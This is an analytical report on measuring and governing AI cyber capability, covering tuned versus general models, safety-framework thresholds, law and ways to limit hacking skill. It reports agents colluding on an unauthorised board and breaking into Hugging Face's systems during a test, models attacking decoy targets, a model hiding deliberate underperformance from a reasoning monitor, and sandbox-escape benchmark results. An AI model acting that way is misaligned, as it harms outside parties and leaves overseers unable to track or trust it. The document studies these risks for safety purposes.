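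Refusals also make the comparison harder. If a general model refuses a share *r* of the tasks, and would otherwise have solved them at the same rate as the rest, its score without refusals would be its actual score divided by (1 − *r*). Setting this equal to the tuned model's score gives the share of refusals that would fully explain the tuned model's advantage.

| Generation | General model | Cyber-tuned model | Difference in points | Refusals that would explain it |
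|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (June version) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 | 34% of tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 | 6% of tasks |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 | 13% of tasks |

OpenAI says it tested Sol and Astra on ExploitGym "without production safeguards", which leaves unclear whether the models' trained refusals were still in place. They probably were, because OpenAI describes Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench in the same way, and it had said two days earlier that Astra achieved that score with Daybreak Blue access, which removes only the outer layer of safeguards.

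With the same access, Astra refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, a new OpenAI test, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only where it could not get an exploit to work remotely. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* reports that the test uses known flaws in widely used applications such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. Perhaps Astra refused because attacking a server over a network looks more like a crime than attacking a prepared copy of a browser engine. Astra scored 100% on another exploit benchmark, and its zero on this one was due to refusals rather than lack of skill.

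OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber usually beats Astra even where Astra does not refuse. If so, some of GPT-6 Cyber's advantage is probably real skill. On a test of finding flaws in web applications without their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32.0%. But it is unclear from OpenAI's claim how much of the 6.1-point lead on ExploitGym would remain if Astra had refused nothing. Longer reasoning is another possible explanation, at least in the previous generation, because OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and so uses more tokens.

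If the settings differ, the gains of 1.8 and 6.1 points can't be interpreted reliably. Comparisons within one set of results are more reliable. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra under the same stated conditions, and the press coverage of GPT-6 Cyber gives both tuned models' scores together. The tuned models differ by 16.4 points, and because both rarely refuse requests, this may be a better estimate of how much exploit skill rose between the generations than the 12.1 points between Sol and Astra.

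Such a gap would appear if refusals had lowered Astra's score more than Sol's. OpenAI did train Astra to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. However, OpenAI may have become better at tuning, which would also widen the gap between the tuned models.

On either estimate, the new generation brought a larger gain than tuning did in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 pairs. But OpenAI has trained general models directly on vulnerabilities since GPT-5.3-Codex, so the step from Sol to Astra may also include security training. Comparing the tuned models with the general ones measures only the effect of adding more security training at the end. The larger generational gain therefore does not show that broad training matters more than security training.

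Outside testing does support the improvement between the general models. Besides the real-software challenges, of which Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, Irregular ran shorter tasks in separate areas of security. Astra succeeded on 100% of the tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, and Sol on 85%. In evasion, meaning avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, so even a large general advance left this attack skill almost unchanged.

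### What the added training changes

GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test in which the model searches the current release of an open-source project, builds the most damaging exploit it can and judges how severe the flaw is. OpenAI had trained it for that work. It did not beat Sol on every test, which is odd if tuning adds a general hacking skill.

Sol did better than the tuned model on another internal test, which required finding flaws in a repository, proving them and writing them up. OpenAI thinks the tuned model lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench, where the usual limit is 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600, so the tuned model may have had the skill but used its turns less efficiently. An evaluator who had only the ExploitBench result would conclude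 that security training had made the model worse at exploitation, the opposite of what the ExploitGym result suggests.

OpenAI also points to flaws that its tuned models have found in real software. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, found that the compiler in Chrome's JavaScript engine skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly treat it as inside the list and leave out the usual check. An attacker could use this to read or overwrite other objects in memory. GPT-5.6-Cyber found a second flaw that made it possible to escape the engine's sandbox.

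This work is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the tuning was necessary. Astra, a general model, also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws when OpenAI tested it on the same engine. To measure how much the tuning contributed, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same code, budget and expert help.

In its most striking result, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948, according to ETV Bharat, while GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. But GPT-6 Cyber differs from Sol in both its base model and its tuning, and without a figure for Astra, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each.

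### What a scaffold adds

In the Linux comparison, OpenAI kept the same research set-up but changed the model, and the number of working exploits rose more than fivefold. The choice of model still mattered with a good scaffold, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Stanislav Fort's argument that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model.

Changing the scaffold around a fixed model can also make a large difference, though the clearest example comes from outside security. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. OpenAI's launch post reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using a harness with settings that OpenAI chose. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026) that the same model scored 62.7% on its standard harness. The stronger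 harness manages the model's context, the text it can see at one time. An attack on a large network also produces more text than a model can hold at once, so better context management might help there too, but the puzzle result doesn't show by how much.

Scaffolds also keep changing after release. When OpenAI launched Astra, it added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding agent, that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work after the context fills up. Previously, the agent compressed old work into a summary, which could omit why an attempted fix had failed. Losing track of failed attempts also wastes effort in exploit development. A cyber test run with the older memory system might therefore understate what the same model can do with the new one.

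Fort's own experiment at AISLE, which tested eight small models on one of Anthropic's showcase bugs, suggests a different way a scaffold can help. If small models can recognise a flaw once someone has picked out the right function, a scaffold that shows a small, cheap model each function in a codebase in turn might find many of the bugs that seem to need a frontier model.

Most functions are sound, and most of Fort's models also flagged the repaired code, so false alarms can far outnumber real bugs. In a codebase with 20,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a hypothetical model that flags 90% of the flawed functions and 30% of the sound ones would find nine bugs and raise about 6,000 false alarms. No team could review that many by hand.

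A scaffold can separate true reports from false ones by requiring code that triggers each suspected bug, as Cloudflare's did. But writing that code takes more skill than recognising a suspicious line, so small models are likely to be weaker at this later stage. One solution is to have a cheap model search for bugs and an expensive one check them. That may be a good commercial design, and it would support Fort's view that the most capable model need not do every job, but it would not show that small models can replace that model.

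Security firms have mostly built on general models. Neowin describes an OpenAI partner programme that lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 for their work. OpenAI also offers a plugin that sorts reports from existing scanners and sends the results to a company's tracking system. Much of the value of such a product comes from connecting the model to the tools a security team already uses. A cyber benchmark would measure little of that value, and the connections would be of little use to an attacker.

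Other systems combine several models. Help Net Security reports that agents running GPT-6 Cyber alongside other OpenAI models chained vulnerabilities to escape from virtual machines and run code on the host computers. Scoring each model separately would not measure what the models can do together.

### Small models trained only for security

As of 2026, there is little sign that any small, security-only model rivals the frontier general models at exploit development or attacks on whole networks. The strongest tuned models are versions of frontier models. Google's Flash Cyber line is the best-known attempt at a smaller tuned model, but its selling point is cheap, repeated scanning, and Google also gives defenders Argon.

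Older evidence also favours general models. In 2025 the security company Forescout tested 50 models on finding flaws in short pieces of code and writing exploits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*, general commercial models did best, even though their safeguards sometimes hindered them. Models that criminals had tuned for malicious use, such as WormGPT, did worse, partly because they were unstable and could handle only short contexts. The 16 open-source models did worst.

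That study is a poor guide to how capable today's models are, since only three of its 50 models could write the hardest exploit and current models have gone far beyond that. It also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the criminals had probably started from weaker models. It shows only that removing refusals and adding malicious examples did not make up for a weaker base model.

A small model could do well at a narrow task such as sorting reports or spotting one familiar class of bug. Exploit development is less suited to specialisation because each target is a different program that the attacker has to understand before breaking it. Millidge's prediction that security training can bring smaller open models to the level of Mythos Preview may still be right. To confirm it, someone would have to build such a model and run it on a whole codebase or network without first pointing it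 to the relevant function.

### Which system to test

OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber separately from Sol, the general model it was tuned from. Under its Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's abilities are, OpenAI had rated Sol "High", one level below the top rating, "Critical". The tuned model did better on some of the tasks it was trained for, but OpenAI judged that it also fell short of Critical. The separate assessment was necessary because even a moderate gain over Sol could have made the model Critical. By contrast, tuning could not have raised the rating for GPT-6 Cyber, because its general model, Astra, had already reached Critical.

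A test of the base model therefore covers a variant when the variant's likely gain is too small to affect the decision. In the three published pairs, tuning added between 2 and 14 points on ExploitGym, including any gain from fewer refusals. A developer doesn't need to test every variant if the base model is far below the level at which it would act, but has to test the tuned model itself if the base model is close to that level. A margin based on one benchmark would also be unsafe for a variant trained on something else. For example, Sol and Astra had nearly the same evasion score, but tuning aimed at evasion could raise that score without much effect on ExploitGym.

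To test the base model properly, evaluators also need a copy without trained refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They need a good scaffold and at least as much time as real users will have. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing model and agent capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for relying on Astra's earlier cyber tests, provided those tests ran long enough to represent an agent that can run indefinitely.

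Capability results can't replace tests of conduct. In OpenAI's version of ExploitGym with decoy targets, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the decoys alone in 94.49% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%, both without a prompt reminding them of the limits. Sol, the base model of GPT-5.6-Cyber, had targeted decoys in about half of OpenAI's earlier tests. The versions of the test may differ, but further training can evidently change a model's conduct as well as its capability. In this case, the tuned model may have been safer than Sol.

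A developer can't test every agent that customers will build, but it can test the base model in a strong scaffold and repeat the test when a new scaffold brings a large gain on other long tasks. The developer of a closed model also decides who may train a variant, and can withdraw access if an agent turns out to be more dangerous than expected. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, anyone can train away the refusals and train the model further on security tasks, and the developer can't take the weights back. The developer would therefore have to make and test an attack-tuned version before publishing the original.

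## How cyber results become thresholds in safety frameworks and law

Nobody has to act on a test result unless someone has decided beforehand what should follow from it. The large developers have written such decisions into documents called frontier AI frameworks, and lawmakers in Europe and California have added their own rules.

### From a feared harm to a threshold

Setting a threshold starts with defining a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company then writes a threat model, which describes who could cause that harm and by what steps. One cyber scenario OpenAI used in 2026 involves an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely deployed system. The threshold describes the capabilities a model would need before such a scenario became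 realistic.

Nobody can test directly whether a model would cause a catastrophe, so evaluators use proxies. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, it adds slower work, such as attacks on real products or tests by outside specialists. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the results, taking into account how reliable each test is, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

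OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place while still developing it.

Proxy tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. A model that fails simple security puzzles is unlikely to be able to break into a bank's systems, but a model that solves them all might still be unable to do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't prove that it has.

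OpenAI tracks only a few abilities in this way. To qualify, an ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it with tests that closely reflect that harm. The harm must also be new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to repair. None of these criteria concerns where the ability came from or how well a general score predicts it. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because its risks didn't meet the criteria, but kept cyber. Under these criteria, a general score could replace cyber tests only if it reflected the harm as closely as those tests do.

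### The thresholds developers use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table gives four of them in close paraphrase. OpenAI was still using its definition of Critical in September.

| Developer | Level | What the model can do, or what happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
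| OpenAI | Critical | With tools but no human intervention, develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, given only a high-level goal, devises and carries out a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automated takeover, start to finish, of a company-sized network protected to best practice |
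| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through long-form fraud and scams at scale |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploit chains, complex malware or large hidden intrusions |

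Anthropic's row comes from an older policy. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy page (April 2026) lists a comprehensive rewrite dated 24 February, eleven days after the forum's report, so the row is not a guide to how Anthropic treats cyber now.

The definitions require very different evidence. A cyber range can test for Meta's first outcome fairly directly. Meta's second outcome also depends on how quickly defenders work, so the same model could meet it one year and not the next. Meta's third outcome, fraud, doesn't require breaking into anything, so a model could be excellent at it and still fail every exploit test. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of expected harm, which no benchmark measures.

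Despite these differences, the Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds mostly describe a model that either significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks by itself. The members broadly agree that no single test should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The forum recommends checking whether a model is significantly better than other available tools at the steps that usually hold attackers back: planning, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target alone.

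The forum concedes that its members have no shared definition of "significant" help or "state of the art" security, and that most frameworks don't discuss what skilled, well-funded state groups could do with a model. This is a gap because the same report suggests that these groups may be the most capable of causing great harm.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's High threshold. It objects that the definition is vague and depends on "automating" attacks, although a model might make human attackers far more effective long before it could replace them. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI's document for regulators partly addresses it by starting the equivalent tier at substantial help to small organisations. But almost all the tests described so far run the model alone, so evaluators would still have little evidence about how much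 the model helps a person.

These assessments already take general ability into account. The benchmarks that the forum's members cite as evidence of cyber capability include SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use. It is a reasonable supporting measure, but relying on it would be risky because some small models did well at software repair and badly on CyberGym.

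### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Until August 2026, OpenAI had rated no model above High for cyber capability. Then a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model still in development, showed large gains in coding and security. After also consulting experts, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, though this did not mean the model had reached it. OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

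OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench, both of which it had used to judge the High level, because models had nearly reached the maximum score. It replaced them with harder tests, including ExploitBench. One ExploitBench task shows how recalling known flaws could have inflated Astra's perfect score. OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for a flaw from 2023, which Astra failed to exploit. Astra then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to take over the program. OpenAI also had evidence that Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws too recent to remember.

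The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system, both with their defences on. Because the threshold requires a model to work without human intervention, OpenAI let its experts only supervise for safety and check the results, not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard debugging tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants.

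After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. An automatic grader would probably have recorded a success at 29 hours, against a target that was too easy. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

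Irregular's outside tests were less conclusive. Astra found and used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether this amounted to "many hardened real-world critical systems". It had demonstrated the capability on two such systems itself, and Irregular had found serious flaws in several others but had not broken the best-defended ones. No score could have settled the question, because the framework doesn't define "many" or "hardened". OpenAI publishes numerical marks for biology, such as 31% on a virology test, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but it published no equivalent for its cyber tests. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

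The decision was reasonable because the opposite mistake could have been much worse. AISI's Zero Energy result in December also supports it. In that test, Astra took over a network with strong controls after being told only the goal. This is close to the second half of the Critical definition, although nobody was defending the network. Outsiders can't check the September decision because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products while their flaws may still be unpatched.

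OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A single general rating could not have conveyed these differences. Astra's gains over the earlier-generation model Sol were also uneven. Its cyber results were far better, but on a test of predicting which modified virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529.

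The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, before it announced the Critical finding.

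OpenAI's announcements describe its new controls but do not set out a Critical standard that an outsider could compare them with. This weakens an argument OpenAI could make, that the duty to halt began only with the formal finding, by which time the controls existed. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising to do so. The threshold did cause costly delays, but OpenAI was working out what the threshold required as it went along.

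### The two stages in law

Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, which models the law covers is a separate question from which dangers their developers must assess. Coverage depends on general capability. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results. Training compute is a crude stand-in for capability, but a developer can calculate it before testing the model.

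At the second stage, the developer examines each danger separately. OpenAI's governance framework, which summarises how the company follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Cyber offence covers lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they can do.

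Of the four categories, OpenAI divides cyber offence into three tiers, the highest of which repeats its Critical threshold almost word for word. It has no settled tiers for manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The law uses one general measure to decide which models to examine, but that measure doesn't determine the results.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar design. As signed in 2025, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines catastrophic risk by a list of dangers, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. On its face, that wording fits an agent acting alone much better than a criminal who uses a model to write an exploit, so the act singles out cyber more narrowly than the European categories do.

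The legal definition of harm is also much broader than the one in OpenAI's voluntary framework. OpenAI's document for regulators covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the voluntary framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet both use the same top cyber tier. Either a less capable model could already cause a billion-dollar incident, which would make the tier too high for its legal purpose, or OpenAI expects the lower tiers to cover such incidents, but the company doesn't explain which.

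### Three rules on an invented case

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases twenty models in a year, most of them small. It measures general and cyber ability on a common scale, as Epoch AI's two indices do. A model needs cyber safeguards if its cyber level is 160 or higher. A full cyber test takes a specialist team three weeks.

Model X has a general score of 156 and a cyber level of 161. This 5-point lead in cyber ability equals about four months of progress and is roughly the same as the estimated leads for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Model Y has a general score of 161 and a cyber level of 157. The other eighteen models are below 160 on both measures, and four of them have general scores above 150.

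| Rule | Model X (needs safeguards) | Model Y (does not) | Team-weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general score replaces cyber tests, with a limit of 160 | Released without safeguards | Restricted for no reason | 0 |
| A general score of 160 triggers cyber tests | Never tested, so released without safeguards | Tested and cleared | 3 |
| A general score of 150 triggers cyber tests | Tested and restricted | Tested and cleared | 18 |
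| Every model takes the cyber tests | Tested and restricted | Tested and cleared | 60 |

The first rule takes no extra work to apply, but it misclassifies both models. It leaves X unrestricted for attackers and keeps defenders from using Y without any safety benefit. Lowering the limit to 155 would restrict X, but also every harmless model above 155.

Using the general score as a trigger for a cyber test removes the second kind of error, because the test clears Y. The first kind remains if a dangerous model's general score is below the trigger. Suppose models' cyber levels exceed their general scores by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Of the models whose cyber level is exactly at the limit of 160, a trigger of 160 would miss about nineteen in twenty, and a trigger of 150 about one in twenty. If cyber ability usually exceeds general ability, a trigger set at the limit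 would therefore miss most models that have only just become dangerous.

A model that slips past the lower trigger has probably been trained specifically for attacks. Testing every model that has had security training, whatever its general score, would catch most of these models. A developer can do this easily, but a regulator would have to rely on the developer to disclose the training.

Testing every model catches X whatever its general score, but takes more than three times as much work as the lower trigger. In this case, the extra 42 team-weeks go to testing fourteen models that were never close to the limit. A small company that releases only weak models would do this work for almost no benefit. Much of it could be avoided by giving every model automated tests that take little work, and the full test only to those that do well. OpenAI's framework is similar. Every frontier model the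 company plans to release takes the automated tests, but a model it fine-tunes or shrinks from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a large gain in capability.

The Frontier Model Forum also suggests using training compute as a trigger to decide which models to examine, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. The European design works the same way. Both approaches are sound as long as the first filter is inclusive and someone can add a model it missed.

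A general trigger is most useful during training, because running a full cyber test at every checkpoint would be impractical. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining using little compute.

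But perplexity would be a poor guide to cyber ability by itself. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Training a model to write exploits through reinforcement learning would probably barely change its perplexity either, so the measure could miss the kind of training that puts a model's cyber ability ahead of its general ability. The proposal therefore needs to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI wants to do.

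### When the attacker is the model

A completely separate track for cyber would tend to treat cyber skill as something that dangerous people might misuse, and so as a question of who gets access. This is a serious weakness, because a model can also attack a system that nobody asked it to attack, and then rules about customers don't help. OpenAI therefore plans for severe cyber harm from both malicious users and misaligned models, which act against what their developers and users intend.

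The second pathway occurred in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking the ExploitGym test. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. No malicious user was involved, and the models were not on public release in that setting, so a rule about access would not have prevented the attack.

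The incident also weakens the argument, made in the forum post that criticised OpenAI's thresholds, that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models available only through a company's servers because the company can withdraw a model once the misuse becomes clear. This is a good argument about misuse by customers, but it doesn't apply to a model that attacks an outside company while its developer is still testing it.

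Cyber skill also undermines protection against other dangers. A biology test, for example, is of little use if the model can break into the computer that grades it. Developers test models in isolated sandboxes and watch them with monitoring software. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to bypass such controls and act alone for long periods could leave the company unable to track or mitigate any of its other risks.

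OpenAI now tests for something close to this. Its Sandbox Bench contains 22 challenges based on the kinds of software its internal systems use, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. These results show that the first layer of protection is much weaker against the newer model, but they do not mean that Astra could escape, because OpenAI says the real systems have further layers behind this software.

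On this view, cyber skill should be assessed as part of the whole model, because the harm a misaligned model could do depends on its cyber ability as well as its inclinations. Someone who assessed cyber skill separately might approve a model for use by vetted security professionals without asking whether it was safe even to run in the laboratory.

A separate cyber score can inform both an assessment of misuse, which leads to access rules, and an assessment of misalignment, which leads to stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring. OpenAI's framework already connects the two by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise begins with containment during research and considers misuse by customers only when it discusses external deployment.

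A misalignment assessment, though, also has to cover whether the model would attack without permission and whether anyone would notice. Astra's cyber ability rose sharply, but the model left alone the decoy targets that Sol had often attacked. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra can control what it reveals in its written reasoning. A single general rating would have hidden these differences, and a cyber rating alone would have missed the changes in the model's willingness to attack and in how easily it can be monitored.

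That loss of visibility also affects the thresholds. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI had ordered the deception, so this doesn't show that Astra would try it unprompted. But a developer can clear a model with a low cyber score only if the model was trying to do well, and OpenAI admits it probably couldn't reliably catch one that wasn't.

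## Whether cyber skill can be limited without limiting the rest of the model

A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking is most useful if its developer can limit that skill alone. Otherwise the developer can only release or withhold the whole model, the same choices it would have after a poor general rating.

A developer can try to keep cyber skill out of a model, or leave it in and stop most people from using it. Keeping it out would protect against more threats, because a model that can't write exploits can't attack anyone on its own initiative and is no help to someone who steals it. So far, though, developers have had much more success limiting use.

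### Leaving material out of training

The AI company Reflection tried the most direct approach with Beam, an open-weight model it released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection curated the training data to exclude operational offensive content, such as collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods. It also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests.

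Reflection then ran Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. On the 14 hard challenges, it had the second-highest count among the open models compared, none of which solved more than six. Overall, Beam beat the other Western open models but not the leading open models, the best two of which solved 31. These results indicate that the filter left Beam with a good deal of cyber skill.

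These results don't show how much skill the filter removed, because Reflection gives no score for a copy of Beam trained on the unfiltered data. The refusal training may also have lowered Beam's score, because a refusal counts as a failure. Most of the other models solved nearly all the easy challenges, but Beam missed five of them despite doing so well on the hard ones. This is odd, because a model that lacked skill would normally fail the hard challenges first. Refusals could explain this, as could chance or the scaffold, which Reflection had not tuned for security work.

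It is also unclear how thorough the filter was. In its account of pretraining, Reflection describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and says detection tailored to individual harms will come later. It also trained Beam intensively on software engineering and terminal use, which teach many of the sub-skills needed for exploit development.

The comparison missing for cyber skill has been made in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them trained on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on general tests, and they lacked knowledge of the filtered subject even after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

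Filtering training data would probably work less well for cyber than for biology. A model can be good at biology without knowing a particular fact about a pathogen, but it can't be good at programming without being able to read code, form a guess about a bug and test it. An agent with web access can also look up a published exploit technique that its developer filtered out. Filtering seems most likely to remove specialised attack techniques and least likely to affect vulnerability discovery.

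### Taking the ability out afterwards

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used test of it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their own unlearning method adjusts the model to minimise

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

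Here h is the activity in one of the model's layers, and h₀ is the activity in the same layer of the original model. The first term pushes the activity on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled up by c, so that later layers can make little use of it. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text close to h₀, and α sets the weight of this term.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method cut the cyber score from 44% to 28%, where guessing would give 25%, and lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by only about one point. Within that test, the model kept its knowledge of computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory computer security, which any defender needs. The method could therefore remove security knowledge while sparing the rest of computing, but it removed harmless security knowledge along with the dangerous kind.

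In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues later found that most of the knowledge was still there and could be recovered with a small amount of further training, even on unrelated text. The benchmark also tests only knowledge, which is a poor guide to practical skill.

Anthropic has tried something similar on a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model in April 2026, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. It did not say how, or claim that the attempt had worked.

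The test results are mixed. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, yet its CyberGym score of 73.1% was no higher than the 74% that Epoch AI reports for the older model. If cyber skill normally rises with coding skill, a flat score is consistent with a successful selective reduction. But *Section 3*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 only 67% on the same benchmark, in which case Opus 4.7 would have improved.

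Results from Anthropic's Firefox exploit test suggest the opposite. Opus 4.6 got at least partial control of the program in 15.2% of trials, and Opus 4.7 did so in 35.2%. Some of that rise may come from differences between test runs, since the score of a third model, Sonnet 4.6, also doubled between the two reports. Opus 4.7 produced a complete exploit in only 1.2% of trials. Anthropic would have to publish results for a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the cyber reduction for readers to tell whether the reduction had any effect.

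Opus 5 found nearly as many flaws as Mythos 5 but built fewer exploits. If its lack of specific security training is the reason, not adding a skill may be easier than removing it. However, withholding security training can't keep exploit skill down indefinitely if general progress also raises it.

### Refusals, classifiers and account limits

Limiting how a model is used does not remove its cyber ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with identical weights and two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Because the weights are the same, Fable 5.1 has every general ability that Mythos 5.1 has, and its users lose access to one only when a safeguard blocks it.

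Anthropic's cyber safeguards rely on classifiers that use probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity as it works. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sorts requests into three classes.

| Class | Anthropic's reasoning | Example | Default for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Almost always harmful, and benign cases are very rare | Developing a computer worm | Block |
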